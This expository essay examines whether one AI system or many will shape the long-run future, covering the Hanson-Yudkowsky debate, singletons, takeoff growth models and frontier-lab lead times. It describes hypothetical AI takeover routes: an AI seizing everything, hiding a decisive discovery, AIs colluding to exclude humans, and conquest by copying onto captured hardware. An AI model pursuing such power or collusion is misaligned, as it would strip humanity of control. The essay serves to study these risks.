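# Will one system or many decide the long-run future, and is a future shared by many lost by default?

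## What is the disagreement about?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "takeoff" for the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two questions about that period matter a good deal for estimating the danger. The first is whether one system will come to control the long-run future. The second is whether humanity is almost certain to lose even if no single system does. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Someone who doubts that a lone AI could seize the world needs a further argument to conclude that the world is fairly safe, and so does someone who fears AI and assumes that the danger is a lone AI.

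### The 2008 debate

The best-known exchange on the subject ran mostly in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog for which both debaters wrote. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller and a transcript of a live rematch in 2011. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.)

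According to Hanson, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring change and risk on an almost unprecedented scale, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals and behaviour are good for people. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

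Yudkowsky expected a research group to spend some years improving an AI until it reached a critical point, where it could improve the machinery with which it makes improvements. Each gain would then help to produce the next, and the AI's ability would rise rapidly towards the limits of its hardware. (He credited the basic idea to the mathematician I. J. Good.) He thought this would be fast by human standards, perhaps taking a week, but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Along the way the AI would get tools that nobody else had, such as molecular nanotechnology, which builds machines from individual molecules, and these would enable it to take control of the world. How it used that ability would depend on its goals. Yudkowsky represented the choice facing an AI with no regard for people as a payoff of 10 for sharing and trading against 1,000 for taking everything, and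 expected it to take everything. An AI with carefully chosen goals might instead set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it.

Hanson expected whole-brain emulations, or "ems", to come first. These are computer models of particular people's brains, accurate enough to talk and work. Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. After one succeeded, investors would rush in, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. Firms would sell em labour once it cost well below a human wage. Ems would then work on better ems and chips, and if past economic transitions are a guide, the world economy would come to double every week to month, compared with roughly every sixteen years in 2008. AIs of new design would come later, built by many developers who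 shared standards and copied from one another. Some owners would grow extremely rich, and a leading nation might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but nobody would get far enough ahead to take over the world. Humans who no longer produced anything would live on a tiny fraction of the world's income, which Hanson thought would be plenty amid so much wealth. He presented this as a forecast and denied that it was the world he wanted.

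Both men thought that the answer determines what to work on now. If the first AI past the threshold gets to decide everything, its goals are what matter, and Yudkowsky concluded that somebody had to solve in advance the mathematical problem of giving an AI exactly the right goals and keeping them intact through a billion rounds of self-modification. If many projects advance together, the useful work looks more like economics and law. Hanson suggested that rival projects buy shares in each other and exchange information, and that developers carry insurance against the harm their creations might do. He also thought it would be dangerous to act on Yudkowsky's forecast if it was wrong. Neighbours of a project that announces an AI to take over the world will see the announcement as a declaration of war, and a race can become winner-take-all just because everyone believes it is.

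Each also said what he would do if the other turned out to be right. Hanson wrote that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if Yudkowsky's assumptions held. Yudkowsky wrote that if minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over, he would turn to uploads and try to have them set up a central constitution. So they disagreed largely about what the world is like, and much less about what to do under the same assumptions.

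### Local, global and the singleton

The debate's vocabulary has also caused confusion. Early on, Hanson published a list of factors that decide how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the others, and called it "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that the title should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and Hanson apologised and reworded a sentence. Yudkowsky's point was that how much power a mind has is a separate question from what it uses that power to do to people.

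In a local takeoff, most of the growth happens inside one project or system, which leaves the rest behind. In a global takeoff, many systems and firms advance together by trading with and copying one another, and none gets far ahead. Yudkowsky described cases in between, in which a technology lets the leader get far ahead if participants keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they share them. He thought nanotechnology was probably like that, but that with AI one participant could end up able to take over even after everyone had tried to share.

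A local takeoff can give its winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. If the winner does take control, the result is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

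Bostrom uses "singleton" more broadly than the word may suggest. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. A civilisation whose members have all come to hold the same fundamental values could also qualify, since Bostrom counts the shared values together with their holders as an "agency" in a broad sense. He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. If enough people adopt it and can check on one another, the holdouts find it in their interest to join, and the code may end up coordinating the whole world without a ruler. A singleton can contain many kinds of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and one run by a superintelligence might be almost undetectable in daily life. But *Singleton*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, notes that a singleton may wipe out the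 civilisation over which it gains power. All of Bostrom's examples can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely quit alone.

The alternative is a multipolar world, where several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. The world of 2008 was multipolar, as is any world where sovereign states or AIs of comparable strength have to bargain with or deter each other. Either kind of order might become practically impossible to reverse, a condition known as lock-in.

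The word "global" has two senses in this disagreement. In "global takeoff" it means that growth happens all over the economy, while in "global government" or "global order" it describes how far somebody's authority reaches. The two are easily confused because a local takeoff is the kind that most easily leads to global rule. Both senses appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. Shulman sketched a national project that copies a few loyal, carefully selected people as ems, has the copies do billions of person-years of research in secret and then extends its control to the rest of the planet. This is a purely local takeoff, yet Shulman called its result "a global singleton". Readers therefore have to check which sense a writer intends by "global outcome".

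How a takeoff unfolds and who rules afterwards are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | A singleton results | A multipolar world results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Local takeoff** | One AI improves itself far beyond everybody else and takes control, as Yudkowsky expected of an AI with no regard for people. | A project gains the power to take control, declines to use it and lets the others catch up. |
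| **Global takeoff** | Many ems and firms advance together, then agree to put themselves under a central authority that answers to a majority vote. | Ems, AIs and their owners trade under property rights and no power can overrule the rest, as Hanson expected. |

Yudkowsky raised the case of a leader that declines to take over, asking Hanson whether someone handed unlimited power could avoid taking over the world by doing nothing with it. He thought a person who feared destroying the world would be right to do nothing, and that calling this "taking over the world" would stretch the ordinary meaning of the phrase. But a superintelligence that leaves everyone alone while quietly blocking every rival is still a singleton under Bostrom's definition. So even a well-behaved leader has to give up its lead to leave a multipolar world behind.

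A singleton formed by agreement needs no leader. Yudkowsky's fallback was a central constitution, a kind of operating system for uploads in which a majority vote would control the highest level of access, so that their descendants would not have to race each other for the resources of space. Bostrom describes a slower route, on which support for a single authority grows as coordination failures become more painful, perhaps after a catastrophic war. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. His "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. Because the hypothesis sets no date, Bostrom could be right even if Hanson is right that no project will pull ahead during takeoff.

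None of the four combinations is good or bad by definition. A local takeoff could make either a benevolent or a murderous machine the singleton, and a multipolar world might be a peaceful market or a permanent war.

### The claim that a shared future is lost by default

Many people respond to the fear of a single all-powerful AI by hoping for many AIs that keep each other in check. Yudkowsky objected, telling Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. He feared that AIs that had outpaced humans would agree to cut them out of their legal systems. Hanson replied that the AIs would need those same legal systems to keep the peace among themselves.

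The disputed claim is that global scenarios are automatic losses. A global scenario is a future that passes through a global takeoff, so that no single system gains the power to take over. A scenario is an automatic loss if it ends in existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had) unless someone makes a special and successful effort to prevent it. The opposing claim is that humanity can, without any such effort, reach a survivable global scenario, in which it survives and keeps a worthwhile share in the future.

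This claim is about what happens by default, so somebody can hold it and still be hopeful if they expect the effort to succeed. The word "special" has to exclude what people, firms and governments (and, in time, AIs) would do anyway to pursue their ordinary interests. Otherwise the claim is trivially true, since any future in which humans keep their property depends on somebody enforcing the law.

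Ignoring the claim has the same effect as denying it, as a small calculation shows. *Tracing the steps*, a short essay about the 2011 rematch by a first-time author who expects gradual progress and no singleton, assigns a 5% chance to a localized intelligence explosion, 20% to an AI takeover if that happens, and 10% to doom if AI takes over. It multiplies these to get a 0.1% chance of "AI doom". The other 95% of futures contribute nothing to the total, although nobody has argued that they are safe. One commenter objected to this, arguing that there are other paths to superintelligence and that a superintelligent AI could bring about doom without ever taking control. The essay was unpopular and its numbers are guesses, but the same omission is easy to make with better numbers.

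How much is lost depends on how strong a version of the claim is true. The strongest version is that *all* global scenarios are automatic losses. It would be refuted by one believable story in which many AIs share the world, nobody does anything unusual to protect humanity, and humans still keep a worthwhile share. A weaker version is that *most* global scenarios are automatic losses. Its defenders can accept such a story but call it improbable, and the dispute is then about how likely each kind of story is. The weakest version is only that *many* are lost, which is compatible with humanity coming through the typical global takeoff unharmed. Even that would be serious, since a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything by default would be among the largest risks anyone faces.

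In 2008 Yudkowsky came close to asserting the strongest version. He called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", and wrote that any satisfactory outcome seemed to require a singleton, or at least certain stable properties that hold everywhere, enough to prevent a ruinous race for the resources of space or the torture of captive minds in some obscure star system. This implies "all" only if such properties will not arise by themselves. Hanson expected property rights to last because the ems and AIs would want peace, which contradicts "all" and probably "most", but not "many". He also wanted developers to test their creations and slow down where they or their insurers feared harm.

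They also differed over what counts as losing. Hanson expected values to keep changing, as they always have, and did not find this terrible. He gave the example of ems who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them live on. Yudkowsky had asked him what would be good in such a future, and why anyone should expect it to happen if almost nobody valued it. He wrote that if the answer was "nothing", people should be willing to take almost any risk to prevent that future.

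## Why would one system pull ahead of the rest, and has any done so?

Whether a takeoff is local or global depends on how far the best project gets ahead of the next best. In the first week of the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect this gap for any product. The gap widens when past wins make future wins easier, when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and when whoever reaches a resource first can take it easily and defend it. It narrows when firms need inputs from one another, when information leaks, and when competitors follow shared standards, which make leaked information easier to use. Yudkowsky agreed with all of this and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input for its own next round of work.

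Hanson thought history gave reason to expect small gaps between leaders and the rest. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. As a test case, he took the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson suggested that this was an ideal chance for a small group to become dominant by improving its own tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

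Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not made his engineers much faster at building the next tools. He expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would be a different kind of technology.

### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky describes three "tech landscapes". On a smooth landscape, nobody ends up dominating, even if participants share nothing. On a somewhat steep one, a leader can pull ahead as its gains compound and dominate everyone else, unless participants share, which leaves the leader in control of only a small fraction of the progress. Where there are cliffs, or progress is naturally hard to share, one participant may become able to take over the world even if participants share.

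So sharing prevents domination only on the somewhat steep landscape. On a smooth landscape no one would dominate even without sharing, and on one with cliffs, which is how Yudkowsky saw AI, sharing is not enough. He gave two ways it could fail. Participants might pool everything up to some date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that is enough by itself to dominate. Or one might leave the pact and keep its own results secret while still reading what the others publish.

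Yudkowsky gave the same answer to Hanson's worry about self-fulfilling prophecies. He argued that a belief that the winner will take everything can make itself true, because fear stops people from sharing, but only if conditions already somewhat favor a single winner. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky needed a very good additional argument to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and said he had not yet seen one.

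In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later compared countries with species. Even if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the country that knows most doesn't pull further ahead every year, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, since China could easily import what others had learned. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, and their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. A runaway lead therefore requires both growth that builds on itself and a barrier that stops the gains from spreading, and Yudkowsky gave an argument for each.

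### Growth that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky explained recursion with a parable about a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. The friend's income rises once, then stays flat. For his wealth to grow exponentially, he has to keep reinvesting the payments and whatever they earn. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's work to buying a few bonds that paid a low rate.

Yudkowsky's worked example uses Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double about every eighteen months. Intel's engineers already use computers to design chips, but he guessed that computers from ten years in the future would barely speed them up, perhaps shortening the doubling time to seventeen months. So he supposed that the engineers and their paying customers run as uploads on the chips the engineers make, and that robots keep pace with them.

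Say that computing speed in the ordinary world follows s = e^t, where t is calendar time in suitable units. Since human researchers have always thought at the same speed, the same history also fits s = e^y, where y is the amount of time the researchers have experienced. The two laws come apart once the researchers run on their own chips. Experienced time then passes at the speed of the chips, so

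dy/dt = s = e^y.

To solve this, write it as e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t).

In Yudkowsky's shorthand, y = e^t has become dy/dt = e^y, so y goes to infinity as t approaches a finite time C. One doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to thirty-six months.

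Yudkowsky did not believe computing power would become infinite, since physics limits how much computing anyone can do. He called the setup unrealistic and not very interesting, because it makes the researchers' minds faster but not better. He also did not claim that recursion always speeds up progress. If research has diminishing returns, feeding its results back into research makes growth slower, and he expected most AIs never to take off. To get runaway growth, he had to assume that progress depends on the researchers' experienced time, that it stays exponential in that time, and that everything they need (experiments, factories, robots, buyers) speeds up with them.

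Hanson found the model extremely stark, and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed up one another's growth, and together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two factors that feed each other and leaves out the rest, including diminishing returns, can get a curve that accelerates to infinity. For a real takeoff, he wrote, the feedback between the factors would have to be much stronger than everything that works against it.

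Later work in economics shows more exactly when the objection holds. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what happens to the pace of discovery when a technology gets 1% better and outside inputs stay the same. If yearly improvement rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth fades.

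In Yudkowsky's example, a 1% increase in the uploads' speed, s, raises ds/dt by about 2%. (From s = e^y and dy/dt = s it follows that ds/dt = s².) Half of this comes from knowledge building on knowledge and half from researchers thinking faster. The half from knowledge is too high. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1%, and steady progress takes more and more research effort. But even if knowledge contributed nothing, the uploads' speed would still grow exponentially, and with any positive contribution it would grow faster than that.

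Hanson's point about missing factors weakens the other half more. Real researchers also wait for experiments to finish and for chips to arrive, and an AI that thinks twice as fast does not halve those waits.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) needs only the weaker assumption that an AI's ability at AI research, A, improves at a rate proportional to itself. Then dA/dt = kA, so A grows exponentially and never reaches infinity in finite time. Lermen adds that even this growth requires automated researchers to overcome slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns.

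One project can leave the rest behind only if its gains stay inside it. Fast growth doesn't necessarily give any project a lead. If every firm's chips double at the same time, for example, researchers at all of them speed up together.

### Can AIs trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky argued that an AI's gains would stay inside it, because AIs of different designs have trouble exchanging what they know. Somebody writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of past games but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug in, so each program had to learn from the examples. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time, each forming its own concept of it and building further thoughts on that concept. Their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if the two run identical code. If their designs also differ, translation gets much harder.

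Yudkowsky thought the same barrier applied to improvements in code, because a change that helps one mind is of little use to a mind with different source code. Abstract insights, such as a better general algorithm, would be easier to share, but only with AIs that understand what the algorithm is for and how to install it. Such AIs can do their own AI theory, and he thought trade would matter only if takeoff did not happen before AIs reached that level. He made an exception for AIs that their makers design as a family to exchange content.

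He also doubted that a group of narrow specialist AIs could match people by trading with one another. A skill such as biological research draws on the whole mind, so he expected an AI good enough to replace a biologist to be able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could replace a biologist but not learn other jobs to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

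Hanson replied that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and then settles on a few. For example, people once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. In his view, the AI prototypes of 2008 were incompatible because visionaries always go their own way, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough to accumulate improvements.

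By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. He wrote that open-source chess programs had undeniably progressed faster because their developers shared algorithms. He said that this, combined with Hanson's argument, had shifted him significantly, to thinking that a takeoff spread over many AIs was "not completely unthinkable". But he still expected a single system to go first, mainly because he thought improvements would bring such steep gains that little else would matter.

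Yudkowsky considered when an AI would gain more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. An AI with an ordinary discovery is like a novelist, who earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it. But if a discovery would lead to superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds, no sensible AI would sell it, even for a billion dollars. The AI could have everything by keeping quiet for those five seconds, and a rival would be unlikely to find the same trick in time. Yudkowsky said that even he did not find so extreme a case plausible. He also thought that the outcome might be close enough for policy to change it, so that people could give a well-intentioned project enough money, computers and good researchers to become a singleton in a world where no project would by default.

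### Architecture or content?

Hanson eventually traced the disagreement to the distinction between a system's "content", its small modular features, and its "architecture", its most important and least modular ones. If many developers mostly use a common architecture, and AIs get better mainly by accumulating content, the whole sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project would pull far ahead. The disagreement therefore depended on how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone can find new architectural insights.

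Hanson used a simple calculation to show how large a gain Yudkowsky's argument needed. If a system found twenty deep insights, and each doubled its effectiveness and so helped it find the next, its effectiveness would grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough. He was presumably measuring from a project too small for anybody to notice. A firm that already spends billions on AI would need a smaller factor, but it would be hard to miss. In AI research, Hanson saw innumerable permutations of a few recycled concepts, in systems that had too little content.

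Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn most of its content by itself, as a baby does. Hanson thought that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to attend to, and that their parents then direct their attention and tell them things. He thought an AI would likewise need to inherit large chunks of what humans know. He liked Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense down in a form computers can use.

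Neither man described the kind of AI that developers now build, which is a large neural network trained on enormous quantities of text. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Modern training is uncomfortably close to what he dismissed, although the text carries much of the human knowledge that he said an AI must inherit.

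When asked whether he used neural networks, Yudkowsky said he "emphatically" did not. He listed running them on a brain-sized supercomputer among the ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. He said in advance that it would count against him to some degree if programmers with only partial insight used huge amounts of hardware to push a mind fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and that mind could not push itself any further. The models of the past few years look a good deal like that. But they are also generalists, as he predicted, and the same model writes code, translates and answers questions about biology.

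Hanson's sum can also be roughly tested. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings in seven years. They also list estimates ranging from a 1.5-fold gain a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to a tenfold gain a year, for all of development. Twenty doublings would take about thirty-four years at the slowest rate and six at the fastest.

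This is faster than Hanson's 2008 description of the field suggests, except at the slow end of the range. But many groups contributed, and some of the gain probably came from content. Beren Millidge, a researcher they cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

### Who has led, and for how long?

Hanson was largely right about standardisation. Nearly all leading language models are versions of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky could hardly imagine moving content between any two of the designs he saw at AI conferences, but today's firms can read each other's papers and try the ideas on their own models within days.

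Leads have been short as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead has changed hands seventeen times since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks, though a firm that replaces its own leading model can stay in front for longer. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in early September 2026, with Meta third among the laboratories.

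Firms outside this leading group are not far behind either. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That gap was eight points on the index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models were further behind when GPT-4 was new. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that they took more than a year to match it on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

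A lag in months can understate how long open models will take to catch up with the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares the two as of June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model had scored 60, and an open model might take longer than 3.4 months to reach that.

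Followers have kept this close partly because they could build on other AIs without translating one AI's thoughts into another's. Anyone can copy an open-weight model whole. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. The two models can have different designs because the outputs are ordinary text. Lermen cites an experiment in which Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a frontier model's answers about chemistry. The open models also learned dangerous chemistry, even though the frontier model had safeguards. It isn't clear how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation and how much from their own research.

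Yudkowsky was right that it would be easier for an AI to relearn lessons from a large dataset than to trade them directly with other AIs. But relearning has worked well enough to keep followers within months of the leader.

That could change if leaders share less. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, publicly showed how performance in the main stage of training depends on data and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the corresponding results for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, remain largely unpublished.

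All this fits a world where AI improves gradually, or one where it improves somewhat abruptly but enough of the leader's advances leak out to keep it from pulling ahead. Unfortunately, the evidence would look much the same if a sudden jump were still to come. Yudkowsky expected that jump when AIs take over the work of improving AI, so how close they are to doing that is more telling evidence.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

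AI already contributes to AI research, and whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how strong the feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three steps: research effort yields better algorithms, better algorithms yield more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. For each step they estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%, and they multiply the three together. If the product is above one, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power.

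They use 1 for the step from effort to algorithms, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year. They use 6.5 for the step from algorithms to models, taken from the slope of Epoch's index against training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

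The actual figure seems to be about 9%. Opus 4.8 is sixteen points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over sixteen points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way.

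I would not rely heavily on either number, because both could be too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same sixteen points, that is only 2% to 4% per point, not 9%. But if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the estimates above, the same formula puts the threshold at about 7%, which 9% would already exceed.

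The loop also seems to be getting stronger. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the past year and a half can easily hide such a recent rise.

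Other work suggests that the loop through AI capabilities is essential for runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, that estimate that knowledge building on knowledge is not enough without further feedback.

An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. If the code that runs the chips is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, an AI can at most double that efficiency. AI may also get much better at optimising things that are easy to check but stay mediocre at the rest of research.

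Compute also limits who can get ahead. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms then add nothing once A exceeds T. In that case, a small team with a brilliant idea could not pull ahead, but a firm that already had many chips might. That firm would also benefit from a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerates, small differences in skill between firms could lead to large differences in power.

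### How much is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose a follower stays L months behind the leader, and ability doubles every d months. The leader then has 2^(L/d) times the follower's ability. A four-month lead means 1.26 times the ability if the doubling time is twelve months, 2 times if it is four months and 16 times if it is one month.

| Ability doubles every | One-month lead | Four-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
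| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

This is an illustration, because ability has no agreed unit that can double. The nearest substitute is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Lermen assumes that computing power doubles every seven months and algorithmic efficiency every eight. Since 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1/3.7, effective compute doubles roughly every 3.7 months, and a four-month lead means about 2.1 times as much of it. Converting the eight-point gap on Epoch's index with the slope of 6.5 gives a ratio of about 3.4. These estimates are crude, but the gap is currently a small multiple by either one.

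The leader's advantage would grow if progress sped up and the lag in months stayed the same. In August 2025 METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8%. If today's growth rate tripled, effective compute would double about every five weeks, and a developer four months ahead would have more than nine times as much of it as its rival.

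But the lag might shrink, because followers would have better AIs too and could use them to copy faster. If L shrinks in proportion to d, the ratio does not change. Even a project with sixteen times the ability of the second-best may not be able to overpower everyone else combined.

If two systems grow exponentially at the same steady rate, a fixed lag between them means a fixed ratio between their speeds. On Yudkowsky's curve, the ratio grows without limit. Speed at time t is 1/(C − t), where C is the time at which the curve reaches infinity, so a leader who is L ahead is 1 + L/(C − t) times as fast as the follower. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives an example in which the leader is seven days ahead. Seventy days before the leader's curve reaches infinity, the leader is only 1.1 times as fast as its rival. With seven days to go it is twice as fast, and with one day to go it is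 eight times as fast. Yudkowsky imagined that the seven-day lead would eventually give the leader enough of an advantage to shut its competitors down. A comparison at seventy days would still have shown a close race, so a small lead today does not tell us whether one system will pull far ahead.

The real lead may also be larger than it looks, because Epoch can only score models with available test results. A firm that kept its best system for its own research, like the participant in Yudkowsky's example who leaves the pact, would not appear any further ahead until it released something.

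## If one system took control, would its rule be permanent?

Even if many AIs, firms and governments emerge from takeoff with comparable strength, one system might still come to control most of the future. The powers could merge, or one could conquer the rest, and a singleton that prevented every rival from forming would never have to share power again. If many powers can give way to a singleton and that change can't be reversed, it will happen given enough time. A takeoff in which nobody gets far ahead would then only delay the singleton and change who or what it is.

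Bostrom bases the singleton hypothesis partly on a historical trend in which social organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and multinational organisations. If the trend continues, it ends with a single organisation at the top. But Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, think it unlikely that civilisation will stay much as it is into the distant future. This is some reason to expect the present set of states to end, but not to expect a single power to replace it.

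Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, treats singletons as always stable, because any established singleton would have the motive and means to suppress competitors. He concludes that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, since whoever completes it closes off the others. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that a path can be feasible without anybody taking it. If people block the fastest path, or nobody wants to follow it, the slower ones still matter.

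### From many powers to one

According to Hoffman, strong countries don't usually take everything from weak ones because conquest takes a lot of resources, and because enslaving people destroys much of their ability to work, which is often the most valuable thing they have. A weak AI might be less protected, because a conqueror could run copies of itself on the captured computers and use them as productively as the previous owner did. In Hoffman's model, a stronger agent attacks when it expects to gain more than it would by spending the same effort on trade or self-improvement, and everything it captures helps with the next attack.

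The target can make an attack less worthwhile by designing its hardware to become useless on capture, and other agents can band together to punish the attacker. The two sides can also avoid the losses of a war by merging into one agent. If the weaker one holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger one might rewrite its own goals to devote some share of the resources, up to 30%, to the weaker one's goals.

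One country could also outgrow the rest. Assadi, who wrote his paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%. This would be a much larger change, because the ratio of the country's output to the rest of the world's would have to rise 108-fold, while Britain's rose about 17-fold. Even if the rest of the world stopped growing, a country growing by 2% a year would need about 240 years to reach 95%, and one growing by 10% a year would need about 50.

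Controlling 95% of world output might not be enough to conquer the rest of the world. Assadi estimates that North Korea's economy is a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. Conversely, if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world without getting any richer.

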